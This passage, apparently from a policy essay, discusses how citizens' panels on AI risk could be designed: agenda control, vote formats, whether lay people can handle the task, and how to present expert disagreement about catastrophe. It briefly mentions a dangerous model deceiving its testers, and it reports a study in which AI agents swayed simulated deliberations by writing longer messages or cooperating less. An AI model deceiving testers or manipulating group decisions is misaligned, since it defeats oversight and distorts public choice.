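The best protection is to give the sceptics and the concerned equal control over the material. Each camp could add a future and a safeguard that the other dislikes, and the organisers would publish everything they rejected and explain why. But this arrangement also steers the panel, because it makes catastrophe the main subject. The Swiss and Belgian members spent much of their time on jobs, education and trustworthy information, which neither camp represents. Reserving places for citizens' own futures and options helps, but a panel that must decide about catastrophe will always have a narrower agenda than one that chooses its own topics.

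Members should also set the pass marks by secret ballot before they see any scores. Some will still guess which limit would rule out a pause and vote accordingly, but with less information. An oversight committee can watch for unfair treatment, though it may share the organisers' assumptions. In Belgium, the committee met four times and committee members could observe the sessions. The panel members' sense of fairness is also a weak check. Swiss participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people struggle to notice a future or a witness they were never shown.

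Running two panels with material from different organisers would help show whether the material affects the panel's choice. If both panels chose the same safeguard, the material probably mattered little. If they chose differently, the cause might be the material or chance, since votes of 24 out of 40 in one panel and 18 out of 40 in the other could easily result from who happened to attend. Two panels also cost about twice as much as one.

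A permanent assembly offers a cheaper way to share control, because one group of citizens could set the agenda for the next, although somebody else would still need to set the first group's agenda. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* lists agenda-setting among the matters that designers of a global assembly must work out. In the spring of 2026, 99 people from government, business, universities and the public took part in a one-day event in Edinburgh. The resulting report called for a standing citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

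AI tools could also influence a panel's decisions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated people in 5,947 discussions about how to divide a safety budget. Agents had more influence on the result when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. Human groups may behave differently, but a panel could easily guard against such effects by rotating the speaking order and limiting speaking time. In the Belgian panel's own trial, AI summaries of discussions largely matched the facilitators' notes but left out a few details. An omitted detail could be a minority's objection, so members should check any summary before they vote on it.

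### Whether the task is too hard for lay people

Experts predict what the AI safeguards would do, and the forty residents use those predictions to compare several safeguards across six futures. Residents don't need to know how a dangerous model might deceive its testers to decide whether catching it is worth a two-year delay in new medicines. This division of work partly answers a possible objection that the task is unrealistic for residents because even specialists struggle to predict what a safeguard would do.

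The existing panels are somewhat encouraging. In most of the Global AI Dialogues, participants tried the technology, mapped its consequences and proposed measures in six hours. Swiss panel members wrote their 20 proposals in four days. But working out when a proposal would fail is harder than writing a sensible one. The students in The Hague mostly looked at the average, even though they had the right graphs.

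The Belgian panel's task was too large. After three weekends, members said they had not reached a fully developed vision of how AI would affect the economy and power relations, and they recommended a separate panel on the subject. One member agreed with the content of a message but abstained from it because he felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate. A panel that compares futures should therefore consider one decision and a short list of safeguards. Organisers could check understanding halfway through by describing a new future and asking members which safeguards would fail in it and why. If many members can't answer, the panel needs more time or fewer options.

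The people who volunteer may also find the work easier than others would. In Switzerland, 49% of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the survey. The organisers corrected for this, and 37.5% of the final members had a degree. They could not correct for the nine in ten people who never replied, and they suspect that some of these people felt too unfamiliar with AI to reply.

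### Whether comparing futures hides the main disagreement

The more serious objection is that citizens could finish the process without learning that some experts think catastrophe is hundreds of times more likely than others do. They would read about extinction alongside slow growth as if the two deserved equal attention. Sceptics would say this exaggerates a remote danger, while concerned experts would say it makes a probable disaster look like one possibility among six. Both would have a point, and knowing how far experts disagree might change members' minds about an important decision.

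The form of the vote can also hide disagreement. Anthis and colleagues first had AI agents write policy statements on behalf of simulated people, and the agents agreed as soon as they could. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another, and outcomes varied more. When 746 human participants later tried the budget task, most preferred taking part directly to having an AI agent represent them. A panel that approves safeguards one at a time could likewise appear united, as the Polish assembly did. Asking members to rank the safeguards, or to divide a limited budget between them, would make them say what they would give up.

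The panel should therefore hear the estimates after the first comparison. A sceptic and a concerned expert would each give an estimate and the reasons for it, and an analyst would explain the break-even probabilities. Witnesses could also say that they don't have a number. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that former AI researchers warned a New York City hearing in October 2026 that humanity may lose control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk. A panel should hear both kinds of testimony, because the companies' inability to give a number is relevant to how much caution people want.

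Members would then privately write down their own estimates and vote again, and the organisers would publish the votes alongside the estimates. If 28 members supported required testing and their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%, readers could see that the recommendation did not depend on agreeing about the risk. Readers could also see whether members split by estimate, with nearly everyone above 5% supporting testing and nearly everyone below opposing it.

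With this order, members who have already scored the safeguards may become attached to their first choice and give the estimates too little weight. Hearing the estimates first could do more harm, though, if members are as easily swayed as the newcomers at Harvard. Nobody has tested which order works better for AI. An organiser with two panels could find out by giving both the same material in different orders.
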